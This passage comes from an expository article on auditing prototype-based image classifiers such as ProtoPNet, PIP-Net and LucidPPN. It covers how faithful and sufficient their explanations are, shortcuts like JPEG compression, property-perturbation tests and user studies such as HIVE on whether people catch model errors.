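A developer who wants to keep a large backbone can replace the map instead. When Schlinge and colleagues compared models, they used PRP to display the prototypes because the enlarged grid assumes that the backbone preserves positions. *Keep the Faith* (2023) bases its maps on estimated Shapley values, as SHAP does, but for the similarity score instead of the class score. These maps did more than 1,000 times better than ProtoPNet's in a test that measures how far the score falls when the highest-rated pixels are removed. The ratio may be that large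 partly because ProtoPNet's maps scored close to zero. The method also needs small changes to the network's architecture, so an auditor may not be able to use it on a finished model as it stands.

A more detailed map does not always make clear what a prototype represents. *ProtoMask* (2025) shows a ProtoPNet prototype whose PRP map is scattered over the image, and notes that either the map is imprecise or the prototype responds to scattered features. Its method avoids some of this uncertainty by using outlines of object parts to restrict the display in advance, but the result depends on the quality of those outlines.

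A simple check on a finished model is to run the image twice, first with only the box visible and then with the box covered. Suppose a malignant prototype scores 6 on the full image. If it scores 5.8 with only the box visible and 1 with the box covered, the box accounts for most of the match. If it scores 2 with only the box visible, much of the evidence probably came from outside the box. The auditor should repeat the check with different fillings for the hidden area, such as blurred skin and plain grey.

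### The same top match with a different decision

Even a perfectly placed box may show too little of the evidence. In the earlier penguin example, the network chose "royal penguin" by 115 points to 47. A display limited to the best match would show only one reason, a score of 8 for the royal beak.

Soria and colleagues describe a second case, in which the emperor beak and neck patch score 6 and 7 instead of 1 and 3. The royal beak is still the best match, and its score is unchanged.

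| | Emperor beak | Emperor yellow neck patch | Black back, white belly | Royal beak | Royal yellow crests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 6 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 2 | |
| Points for emperor | 60 | 70 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 137 |
| Points for royal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 80 | 30 | 115 |

The network now returns "emperor penguin". The explanation for the first penguin was faithful, because the royal beak did add 80 points. But it was not sufficient, because another image could also gain 80 points from the royal beak and receive a different answer.

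Matches left off a list of the best matches can't score higher than the weakest match on it. If the list contains only the royal beak's 8, every other score lies between 0 and 8. In the worst case for "royal penguin", the three features that favour the emperor would score 8 and the crests would score 0, and the emperor would win by 216 to 120.

Suppose the display adds the second-best match, the neck patch with a score of 3. Every remaining score is then at most 3. In the worst case, the emperor gets 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 points and the royal penguin gets 15 + 80 = 95, so these two matches are sufficient to guarantee the decision. Although the neck patch is evidence for the emperor, including it helps guarantee the royal penguin decision because it limits the remaining scores.

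### Adding matches until the decision is certain

Soria and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general method. It produces what they call an abductive latent explanation, a set of facts about an image's latent representation such that every image sharing those facts receives the same class. Earlier formal methods looked for sufficient sets of pixels, but finding these for a neural network generally takes a lot of computation, and lists of pixels are hard for people to interpret.

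The version closest to ProtoPNet's own display, called top-k, works as follows:

1. Put the prototypes in order of their scores and start the explanation with the highest.
2. Keep the scores in the explanation at their actual values, and let every other score vary between 0 and the lowest one included.
3. For each rival class, set every score outside the explanation to the value that helps the rival most. This is the upper limit if the prototype's weight for the rival is at least as large as its weight for the predicted class, and 0 otherwise.
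4. Stop if the predicted class still wins against every rival. If not, add the next prototype and repeat.

The last layer is a weighted sum, so the check needs only multiplication and addition. Adding prototypes in this order gives the shortest list that the top-k method can guarantee.

Two other versions use facts about individual patches. One, called triangular inequality, uses known distances to put bounds on others. If a patch is at distance 1 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from prototype B, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from B. Under ProtoPNet's formula, the patch's similarity to B can then be at most about 0.06, so the explanation can leave that score out.

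The last version treats each known distance as the radius of a sphere around a prototype. Suppose a patch is at distance 3 from one prototype and 4 from another, and the two prototypes are 5 apart. The patch must lie where the two spheres meet, and that intersection fits inside a sphere of radius 2.4. Each further distance can shrink this region and narrow the range of possible similarities to the remaining prototypes.

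### How many matches the birds need

Soria's team trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of matches that the top-k method needed.

| Image collection | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8.8 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
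| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB (birds) | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

ProtoPNet usually displays ten matches. On average, only the digit images required fewer than that to account for a decision, while the bird images required about 240. CIFAR-100 required nearly 900 of the model's original 1,000 prototypes, a list so long that it offers little advantage over the complete score sheet.

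How the method treats missing scores helps explain these numbers. Each rival bird species starts with ten prototypes of its own. If none of them is on the list and the lowest listed score is 2, the method has to assume that all ten could score 2, which gives the rival 20 points if each has a weight of 1. The method counts the predicted species' own unlisted prototypes as zero. Under these assumptions, even a large lead can disappear unless the list extends to much lower scores.

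The averages do not quite establish Soria and colleagues' conclusion that nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations are misleading for the models they used. Correct predictions for cars needed an average of only 12.3 matches, so ten may well have been enough for many of those images. The share of images that needed more than ten would be a better measure. To allow for errors in how standard software computes distances, the program also sometimes used slightly wider limits than necessary, which may have lengthened some explanations.

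Wrong predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones in every collection whose sample included any errors. For birds, wrong predictions needed an average of 352.0 matches and correct ones 217.0. With triangular inequality, correct bird predictions needed about 671 facts about patches and prototypes, while wrong ones needed all 98,000. The researchers suggest that an unusually long explanation could warn users that the model is uncertain. This seems plausible, but wrong predictions also tend to have smaller leads over the runner-up, and a small lead makes a guarantee harder to reach. An auditor should first check whether explanation length helps identify errors that the lead alone would miss.

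### Whether an audit needs a guarantee

The top-k method guards against every combination of scores that the stated facts allow, including combinations that no real image could produce. The worst case for the first penguin combined strong matches for an emperor beak, a neck patch and a royal beak in one photograph, with no trace of crests. The counterexample with scores of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 also doesn't come from a real photograph that the network got wrong, so it shows that the explanation is incomplete in principle, but not how often this would matter.

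The geometry of the latent space makes some combinations impossible, since a patch cannot be close to two prototypes that are far apart. The distance-based methods account for some of these limits, but not for which latent representations the backbone can produce from real photographs. A much shorter list might therefore be enough to determine the decision for every image a hospital will ever take, even though none of these methods could prove it.

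An auditor who doesn't need a guarantee could search a large set of images for cases with the same top ten prototypes and similar scores, and check whether the model classifies them differently. A different classification would be a concrete fault to show the developers. If the model gave 300 independent matching images the same answer, the rate of different answers among similar cases would probably be below 1%. The auditor would have to decide how close the scores must be, and an unusual patient may have few matches or none.

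An auditor can still use the formal result to check a hospital's claim to a patient that ten listed matches made the diagnosis certain. The top-k method does this in about a second. If the check fails, the hospital can truthfully say that those matches contributed the most points, but not that they settled the diagnosis.

The guarantee also starts from the latent representation, so it doesn't show whether the boxes are in the right place. Two matches could guarantee a diagnosis with both boxes drawn around the lesion, even though a ruler outside the boxes produced much of the scores.

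### How other prototype models compare

In August 2026, the same group (Soria and colleagues) extended the method to other prototype models in *Beyond L2*. These include a version of ProtoPNet, labelled "Gaussian" below, that treats each prototype as a spread of likely positions around a point. The table gives the average number of matches the top-k method needed.

| Model | Birds | Flowers | Pets |
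|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 199 | 99 |
| Gaussian | 95 | 257 | 63 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | not trained | not trained |
| TesNet | 58 | 295 | about 16 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 135 | 131 |

The figure for TesNet on pets is calculated from its reported share of 4.4%, assuming 370 prototypes, ten for each breed. The ProtoPNet results differ from those in the earlier study, where explanations needed 239.3 matches for birds and 287.7 for flowers, so two models of the same design can need explanations of quite different lengths.

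On birds, PIP-Net needed far fewer matches than ProtoPNet at nearly the same accuracy, 82.7% against 83.9%. PIP-Net's softmax leaves most prototypes with scores near zero, so the limit on the missing scores probably falls quickly as the list grows. But the number of matches needed averaged 18 with a standard deviation of 38, so some birds needed much longer lists.

PIP-Net's weights also allow a different kind of guarantee, that the prototypes left out of an explanation could not change the decision. The explanation starts with every prototype that has a non-zero weight for the predicted class, which fixes that class's score exactly. No prototype can score above 1, so a rival class's score has an upper limit. Suppose the predicted class has 5 points and a rival has weights of 4 and 3 on two prototypes outside the explanation, so it could reach 7. Once the explanation includes the first of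 these prototypes, with its score of only 0.1, the rival can reach at most 3.4 and the predicted class is certain to win.

This approach reduced the average for PIP-Net to 103 matches on flowers and 30 on pets. On birds it needed about 28% of all prototypes, many more than the top-k method. Soria and colleagues state that PIP-Net has the shortest explanations on all three collections, but TesNet's explanations on pets appear to be shorter. They also find that sparse, non-negative weights make a model easier to verify, and the bird results support this.

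The two distance-based methods were often too slow. For ProtoPNet on birds, the sphere-based one averaged about 41 minutes per image, compared with one second for top-k. For TesNet and the Gaussian model, both distance-based methods ran out of time on birds.

The researchers warn against comparing the raw counts too closely, because the models have different numbers of prototypes and none had been pruned. ProtoPool's 67 matches were about 30% of its prototypes, while TesNet's 58 were about 3%. But the raw count matters more to someone reading the explanation, and even PIP-Net's average on birds is almost twice the customary ten.

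## Checking what the model counts as similar

Even when a prototype model draws its boxes in the right place and lists every match that mattered, it does not show how the two matched regions are alike. Suppose a malignant prototype shows a dark lesion with a ragged edge and scores 6 on a new image. A doctor cannot tell from the score sheet whether the match is due to the colour, the outline, the rough surface or all of these.

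Training does not ensure that the network measures similarity as people do. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a toy task in which pictures in one class contain a sun or a dog and pictures in the other contain neither. Under ProtoPNet's loss, a single prototype could lie close to both suns and dogs without penalty, because they belong to the same class. A high score for a sun would then puzzle a user who saw the dog patch as the prototype.

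### Compression that people hardly notice

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue that people can interpret ProtoPNet's matches only if patches that look alike to them get high similarity scores and patches with high scores look alike to them. They found violations of both conditions in networks trained on bird photographs.

The researchers tested the first condition with JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail. They compressed all the photographs of 100 randomly chosen bird species out of 200 to a quality of 20%, a change they describe as almost unrecognisable to people. They then trained three ProtoPNets with different backbones on the mixed collection. For test photographs of the compressed species, they recorded the best-matching prototype's score on the compressed version and then on the uncompressed one.

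In the published examples, the similarity score dropped sharply without compression, and different prototypes often became the best matches. The researchers selected these examples and do not report the average drop, so the accuracy figures are better evidence of the overall effect.

| Backbone | Test images compressed as in training | No test images compressed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
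| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The two test sets differ only in the photographs of the 100 compressed species. If these make up half of the test set, accuracy on them fell by 63 to 72 percentage points. The networks had learned to use compression as a shortcut, since its traces ruled out half of the species. This probably also explains why they scored about three to five points higher on the compressed test set than ordinary ProtoPNets do on ordinary photographs.

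An auditor looking through the prototypes of such a network would see heads and wings. Traces of compression run through the whole image and do not appear as a separate object, as a ruler can, so the auditor cannot find them by looking for prototypes that show background. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that the typical noise in MRI and ultrasound images could have a similar effect.

Compressing each training image with a probability of 50%, whatever the species, largely removed the shortcut. Accuracy on the two test sets then differed by less than two points. On uncompressed photographs, the three networks scored between 76.3% and 77.7%. This was about the same as ordinary ProtoPNets, except that the ResNet-34 version lost two points. The similarity scores also became steadier, though compression still affected them somewhat. A developer can apply this remedy only after identifying the property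 that causes the problem.

To test the other condition, the researchers added noise to part of a photograph, changing no brightness value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. A program chose the noise so that a prototype of a bird's head would match the bird's stomach better than its head. They tried this with the five best-matching prototypes on each of 200 photographs. It worked for at least one prototype in 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training on images with added noise reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 percentage points. Such noise is unlikely to arise by accident in a clinic, but the experiment shows that a high score does not guarantee a visible resemblance. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) report in *Birds look like cars* that a prototype model could still identify bird species with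 about 85% accuracy using prototypes from photographs of cars.

Chen and colleagues, who designed ProtoPNet, examined the patches closest to individual prototypes and reported that they generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses or the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. Both findings can be true, because if all the photographs of a species are compressed in the same way, the closest patches may all show compressed albatross heads, and a person will notice only the heads.

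Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but do not dispute that prototypes are useful in general. PIP-Net partly addresses their concern by training on altered copies of each image, which should help with the kinds of alteration the developers include, but not necessarily with others.

### Changing one property at a time

An auditor can find out what a match depends on by changing one visual property of the image and recording how far the similarity score falls. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, developed such a test for five properties:

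- For hue, a program shifts all the colours, so that a blue bird becomes purple.
- For saturation, it blends the image with a grey version of itself.
- For contrast, it blends the image with a uniform grey.
- For shape, it bends the image along a wave.
- For texture, it smooths out fine detail but keeps the outlines.

The importance of a property for a match is the original similarity score minus the score after changing that property. The program compares the prototype with the same position in both versions of the image, so a better match elsewhere cannot hide a drop in the score.

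In the invented lesion example, the prototype with the ragged edge scored 6.0 on the new image. The test might give these results:

| Changed property | New score | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Saturation | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Contrast | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| Shape | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Texture | 3.2 | 2.8 |

A doctor who attributed the match to the ragged outline would be mostly wrong, because the score depends far more on texture. The texture might be the lesion's scaly surface, which could be a valid reason, or the grain of a particular camera. If the prototype has a weight of 1.2 for the malignant class, the change in texture lowers that class's score by 3.36 points through this prototype alone. It will also affect the other prototypes' scores, so the auditor has to rerun the whole model to see whether the diagnosis changes.

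Nauta and colleagues measure a property's overall importance to a prototype by averaging its importance over all the training images, weighting each image by its original similarity score. Suppose three images score 6, 3 and 1, and smoothing the texture lowers these scores by 2.8, 1.2 and 0. The weighted average is (6 × 2.8 + 3 × 1.2 + 1 × 0) / 10, or 2.04, while the plain average is 1.33. The weighting keeps images that hardly contain the prototype's feature from making the property look unimportant.

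The researchers applied the test to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 bird prototypes. For one prototype, which shows red webbed feet, hue mattered most, though a person might think it represents the webbing. The best-matching photographs of other species also showed red feet, whatever their shape. Hue mattered little for another prototype, which appears to show a red eye, and it also matched black-eyed birds with light and dark stripes around the eye. Several prototypes of the white pelican look almost the same to a person, yet one depended mainly on shape and contrast, another on texture, and two on hue.

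These checks against other photographs are useful because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. The statistical check in the paper is less convincing. Nauta and colleagues computed each prototype's general scores separately from the training and the test images to show that the scores do not depend on the choice of images. They report extremely small p-values to confirm that the two sets of scores do not differ, but a small p-value normally indicates that they do. The difference could still be too small to matter, since even a tiny one can be statistically significant with 2,000 prototypes.

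The importance scores also depend on how strongly the program changes each property. A larger shift in hue would usually make hue look more important. The researchers therefore adjusted the five changes until each moved the training images the same average distance in latent space. This is a reasonable convention, but the changes may not look equally large to a person.

ProtoPNet's similarity formula makes it risky to compare importance scores between matches. If a change raises the squared distance by 0.1, the similarity score falls by about 4.4 for a match whose squared distance started at 0.001, but by only 0.05 for one that started at 1. An auditor should compare the five properties within one match, and not conclude that texture matters more for one lesion than for another because the first lesion's similarity score fell further.

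Two properties can also substitute for each other. If either the dark colour or the rough texture is enough for a high score, changing only one will have no effect, and both will look unimportant. Nauta and colleagues leave such interactions to future work. An auditor can look for them by changing two properties at once, which requires ten more versions of each image to cover every pair of the five properties. The auditor can also add properties to the list. Compression would have been an obvious addition for the bird networks in Hoffmann's study, but only to someone who knew that the photographs differed in compression.

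### A picture of a zero that counts for another class

A prototype can also be easy to recognize as a picture but play a misleading role in the decision. In the subtitle of *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) ask whether a 1 can look like a 0. They extended the early design by Li and colleagues, which stores whole-image prototypes and uses a decoder to turn them into pictures. One of their networks used four prototypes to separate handwritten zeros from all other digits with 99.83% accuracy.

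The decoded picture of one prototype is clearly a "0", and the twelve test images closest to it are all zeros. But when the researchers converted the prototype's final weights into shares, 66% went to the class "other digits". A user who saw only the picture would assume the opposite. In the ten-digit version, a prototype that looks like an 8 or a 9 was similarly linked to "0".

The researchers say the "0" prototype drives decisions for the opposing class, which seems too strong. The network multiplies each weight by a distance, so a prototype contributes almost nothing for an image that lies right next to it. The 66% corresponds to a difference of about 0.66 between the two class weights, so the prototype moves the balance about 2 points towards "zero" at a squared distance of 3 and not at all at a distance of 0. The network classified the twelve nearby zeros correctly because the other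 three prototypes decided those cases. The "0" prototype's effect is still the reverse of what its picture suggests, since it supports "zero" most for the images least like it.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on how much a sharp decoded prototype proves. The researchers gave the ten-digit network random prototypes and kept them fixed during training, yet it reached about the same accuracy and its decoded prototypes were still sharp. The encoder and decoder had apparently arranged the latent space around whatever points they were given.

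This evidence comes only from small images of digits and pictures that a decoder generates. ProtoPNet shows real patches and starts training with a positive weight between each prototype and its own class, which makes such a reversal less likely. In either design, an auditor can detect a reversal by reading the weights together with the pictures.

### Showing several patches for each prototype

Chen and Rudin, two of ProtoPNet's designers, later co-wrote *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which accepts part of the criticism. It notes that people often cannot tell from a single patch whether the network is comparing colour or shape. Its method, ProtoConcepts, replaces the single point in latent space with a ball that contains several training patches. If the patches show different birds with the same shade of blue, the user can infer that the colour matters.

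The method also gives every patch inside the ball the same similarity score. Outside the ball, the score depends on the distance to its centre, as in ProtoPNet. If the edge of the ball lies at a squared distance of 0.1, for example, patches at 0.05 and 0.001 both score 2.40, whereas ProtoPNet would give the closer one 6.81. All the training patches in the ball are therefore equally good examples of the prototype.

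Training penalizes larger balls because they can mix unrelated features. A ball that is too small may contain no training patch, and the developers then remove it because they have no patch to illustrate it. In a version of ProtoPool with 202 prototypes, a starting radius of 4.0 left only 61 of them and reduced accuracy to 81.5%. With a radius of 4.5, 188 remained and accuracy was 85.2%. Across several prototype models and backbones, adding the method changed accuracy on birds by at most about one point.

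Seeing several patches instead of one can correct a first impression of what the model matched. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet's single patch suggests that the red throat produced the match. The patches in ProtoConcepts suggest a broader pattern of a grey head, some red or grey on the throat and a white breast. In a small study, people used only the displayed matches to choose which of two species the model had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, where guessing would give 50%.

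The user still has to guess what the patches have in common, and they may share more than one property. A user who sees ten patches of blue wings cannot tell whether the blue or the wing matters to the model. If the patches all came from compressed photographs, they would share that property too, but nobody would see it. An auditor can use the patches to form a hypothesis, such as that the colour matters, and then test it by changing the colour.

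### Separating colour from shape and texture

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) builds the separation of colour from shape and texture into the network. One branch receives a grey version of the image, so it can use shape and texture but not hue. The other receives a coarse version of 28 by 28 coloured cells and processes each cell on its own, so it can use colour but not shape. For each class and each part of the object, such as the head or the belly, both branches give every cell a score between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the two scores for each cell, takes the highest product for each part, and averages these over the parts.

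Suppose the best cell for a bird's head scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for colour, and the best cell for its belly scores 0.8 and 0.9. The products are 0.18 and 0.72, so a class with only these two parts would get their mean, 0.45. The user can see that the head matches in shape and texture but not in colour, which a single similarity score would not show.

The most accurate version used twelve parts for each class. Its accuracy was lower than PIP-Net's on birds (81.5% against 84.3%) but higher on cars (91.6% against 88.2%) and flowers (95.0% against 91.8%). During training, another neural network locates the parts. It learns to divide objects into regions from the class labels alone, so nobody has to mark parts by hand, but the regions may not match the parts that people would name.

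Pach and colleagues also tested how far the models depended on hue, by changing it in the bird photographs without changing the brightness.

| Model | Original photographs | Changed hue |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| LucidPPN, both branches | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| LucidPPN, shape and texture only | 80.3% | 80.3% |

The result in the last row follows from the design, because the grey version of an image hardly changes when only the hue does. PIP-Net lost 31 points, even though its training includes copies of images with altered colours. This loss is not a fault in itself, since colour is a valid way to recognise birds, but a user who thought that PIP-Net mainly compared shapes would be wrong. In LucidPPN, adding colour raised accuracy by less than two points, while a wrong colour lowered it by ten. A hospital with inconsistent lighting might therefore prefer to use only the shape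 and texture branch.

In a study with 60 people, those who saw LucidPPN's explanations identified the model's decision 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who saw PIP-Net's. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

LucidPPN still combines shape, texture and contrast in one score, a limit that Pach and colleagues acknowledge. In the lesion example, the user could rule out colour but would not know whether the ragged outline or the camera's grain had produced the match. Compression artefacts also remain in a grey image. Separating out colour would add nothing for X-rays, which are already grey.

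### Concepts that people have labelled

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, classify images by named properties instead of by similarity to prototypes. People label the training images for concepts such as "ragged border" or "several colours". The network learns to predict these concepts from an image, and a final layer computes the class from the predicted concepts alone.

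Suppose a model scores a lesion 0.9 for "ragged border" and 0.3 for "several colours", with weights of 3 and 2 for the malignant class. The total is 2.7 + 0.6 = 3.3, and the model returns "malignant" for any total above 2. A doctor who can see that the border is smooth can set the first score to 0, which lowers the total to 0.6 and changes the answer to "benign". With a prototype model, the doctor could dispute a match but would first have to work out which features the model had matched.

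The labels take a long time to produce. If a hospital wanted 20 concepts labelled in each of 10,000 images, someone would have to make 200,000 judgements. At six seconds each, about the time lay people needed to tell birds from background in the ProtoPDebug experiments, this would take 333 hours. Doctors judging lesions would probably need longer, and some images would need a second opinion. The standard bird collection is convenient for research on these models because, as Schlinge and colleagues note, its 11,788 photographs already come with labels for the birds' attributes.

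Some features also have no established name. Ma and colleagues give the example of a type of breast tissue in mammograms that is difficult to describe. A prototype can show this tissue, but a concept model can use it only if people agree on a label.

Baniecki and Biecek say the main limitation of these models is that they need labelled concepts, and point to two methods from 2023 that avoid this by generating a list of concepts and filtering it. These methods made it possible to use concept models on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. But if the images aren't labelled, nobody has checked whether the score for "ragged border" is high for lesions that have one.

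Even with careful labels, a backbone computes the concept scores. If most lesions with ragged borders were photographed next to a ruler, the network could learn to predict "ragged border" from the ruler. The named score would then be more misleading than an unlabelled patch, because readers would see a medical reason that the network had not used. To check for this, an auditor can compare the concept scores with doctors' judgements on new images, then erase the ruler and see whether the score for "ragged border" falls.

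## Testing whether people catch errors with prototype explanations

A doctor may see a correctly drawn box, a complete list of matches and an obvious resemblance, and still accept a wrong diagnosis. Checks on the model cannot rule this out, so researchers have to give people decisions to judge and count how often they judge wrongly.

### Performance and preference

A useful study gives participants a task they can get wrong. They can judge whether the model's decision is correct, which is close to what a clinician does, or look for a fault the researchers planted, which is closer to an auditor's work. They can also predict the model's output from the explanation, as in the studies of ProtoConcepts and LucidPPN. This tests only whether people can follow the explanation, because someone who reads that "royal penguin" leads by 115 points to 47 can predict the output without knowing whether the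 bird is a royal penguin.

Many researchers instead ask people which explanation they prefer, a question with no wrong answer. In *XSPLAIN*, Galus, Farganus and colleagues (2026) showed 51 people explanations of a classifier for three-dimensional objects. Participants picked the prototype explanation as the best of three in 48.4% of cases, ahead of versions of LIME and SHAP. Galus and colleagues conclude that their method provides transparency and user trust. But XSPLAIN, like ProDG, leaves the classifier's answers unchanged, and people may prefer the clearer picture even when the answer it explains is wrong.

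Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues (2026), in *PiPS*, asked 26 people to rate prototypes for networks that label every pixel of an image. The average ratings were between 3.15 and 3.60 on a five-point scale. The lowest was for the similarity between prototype and image, and the paper reports it as significantly above the midpoint of 3 (p = 0.043). However, the published test statistic is 3,410.5, and a test with one value per person could reach at most 351. The researchers apparently counted several ratings from each person as independent, which makes a small difference look more certain than it is. A larger survey would measure the ratings more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had noticed a wrong label.

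Borycki and colleagues included one question with a correct answer in their survey about ProDG. Participants saw two sets of generated prototypes, one for classes that the image strongly activated and one for random classes, and chose the set that better matched the image. They were right 73% of the time on ImageNet, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that the prototypes carry some information about the image, but not that people can tell when the network is wrong.

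### HIVE

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with people, which they believed nobody had done before. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, 950 in total, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. On average, participants rated their experience with machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

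The researchers also tested Grad-CAM and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of an image and displays it as a heatmap. All four methods explained decisions about birds. The participants were unlikely to know the 200 species, and the researchers hid the names, so people had to rely on the explanations.

Pilot studies had shown that the full explanations were too complicated. For ProtoPNet, the researchers therefore showed the matches between prototypes and image regions but left out most technical details. ProtoTree had 511 branching points and up to ten steps per decision, so in one task participants saw most of the path and answered only the last two questions.

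In the agreement task, participants saw one decision with its explanation and stated how confident they were that the decision was right. The table shows how often they accepted right and wrong decisions about birds.

| Explanation | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
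| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

People distinguished right from wrong decisions best with ProtoPNet's explanations, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree's, they accepted right and wrong decisions almost equally often.

### Confirmation bias

Kim and colleagues attribute these results to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. A participant who sees a decision and then a matching patch looks for a resemblance, and two patches of feathers nearly always have something in common. Elhadri and colleagues warn that rectangular patches increase this risk. In one study they cite, a ProtoPNet trained on photographs of cheaper and more expensive neighbourhoods used patches large enough to contain several things at once. A reader who expects trees to indicate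 wealth can find a tree in such a patch, even if the network responded to something else.

The agreement task shows that the explanations failed to prevent misplaced trust, but not how much of it, if any, they caused. Some people tend to agree with whatever they are shown, and HIVE had no comparison group that saw decisions without explanations. HIVE left this group out because the species names were hidden, so the group would have had nothing to judge.

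The distinction task reduces the bias by making people compare explanations. Participants saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the one they thought was correct, so guessing would give 25%. When the model was right, they succeeded 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the model was wrong, the figures fell to 26.4% for Grad-CAM and 32.0% for BagNet. The study reports no such figures for the two prototype models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, so its results for this task do not show how often people catch those models' errors.

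Confusion about decision trees does not seem to explain ProtoTree's low score. Participants correctly answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree. But when they had to point out the first step they disagreed with in a ProtoTree explanation, their accuracy was 52.8%, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss.

The difficulty may lie in the matches themselves. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the model's similarity scores and participants' ratings was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The evidence of a mismatch is weaker for ProtoPNet. Kim and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52, neither of them significant, and interpret these as a sign of disagreement. Their wording implies that a negative value would mean agreement, presumably because rank 1 is the closest match. The published p-values of 0.49 and 0.12 are what a comparison of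 about ten points would give, which would be too few to establish either agreement or disagreement.

HIVE also shows why researchers should not rely on self-reports. Participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and lowered this to 3.5 when they learned their scores. Although the explanations had helped them little, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones, such as self-driving cars.

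### Clear prototypes, unconvincing matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected to parts of HIVE's design. They argued that people answer unreliably when rating vague qualities on a fine scale. HIVE also hid the similarity scores and used rectangular boxes, which can include more than the region that matched. Davoodi and colleagues asked simpler questions and outlined the most active region instead.

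They tested six prototype models on birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and similar animals. The models included SPARROW, a version of ProtoPNet trained to keep its prototypes distinct. For comparison, they also tested ACE, which collects similar image regions but does not classify anything. Participants, again from Mechanical Turk, first had to pass a qualifying test.

In the first experiment, people judged whether an outlined region of a picture was a good reason for giving it a label such as "bird" or "car". In the second, they judged whether the region in a new image showed the same thing as the prototype. In both, they saw two examples at a time and could accept one, both or neither. In the third, they predicted the model's answer from its ten best matches.

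| Method | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The first two columns come from 1,304 and 1,984 judged pairs. People found nearly all of TesNet's prototypes clear, but they accepted fewer than half of its matches, even though the researchers had chosen the prototypes that mattered most to each decision. A developer who tested only the prototypes would have concluded that TesNet was easy to understand. Participants could judge only the region that the program had outlined, and the earlier tests of ProtoTree's boxes showed that an outline can be in the wrong place.

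The high figures in the last column, from 607 explanations, need more caution. Next to each prototype, participants saw its class number and a percentage for the strength of the match, and the instructions told them to look at the class numbers. Someone could get the answer right by picking the number that appeared most often near the top of the list, without looking at the pictures. ProtoPool's prototypes belong to several classes, so Davoodi and colleagues listed three numbers for each, and the share of correct predictions fell to 48.8%. In HIVE, where people had to rely on the pictures, they picked ProtoPNet's correct answers only 54.5% of the time.

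The researchers also used only images for which the ten best matches alone led the model to the same answer. On birds, this was true of only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions, and using 100 of its 202 prototypes raised the figure only to 39%. The test images were therefore the easiest to explain, and people could still predict fewer than half of ProtoPool's answers. No participant in the three experiments was asked to decide whether the model was wrong.

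### When a person and a model decide together

In a clinic, the doctor usually sees the model's answer and then makes the final decision. Researchers call the share of correct final decisions the human-AI team accuracy. For a choice between two classes, where rejecting one answer means choosing the other, it is:

team accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

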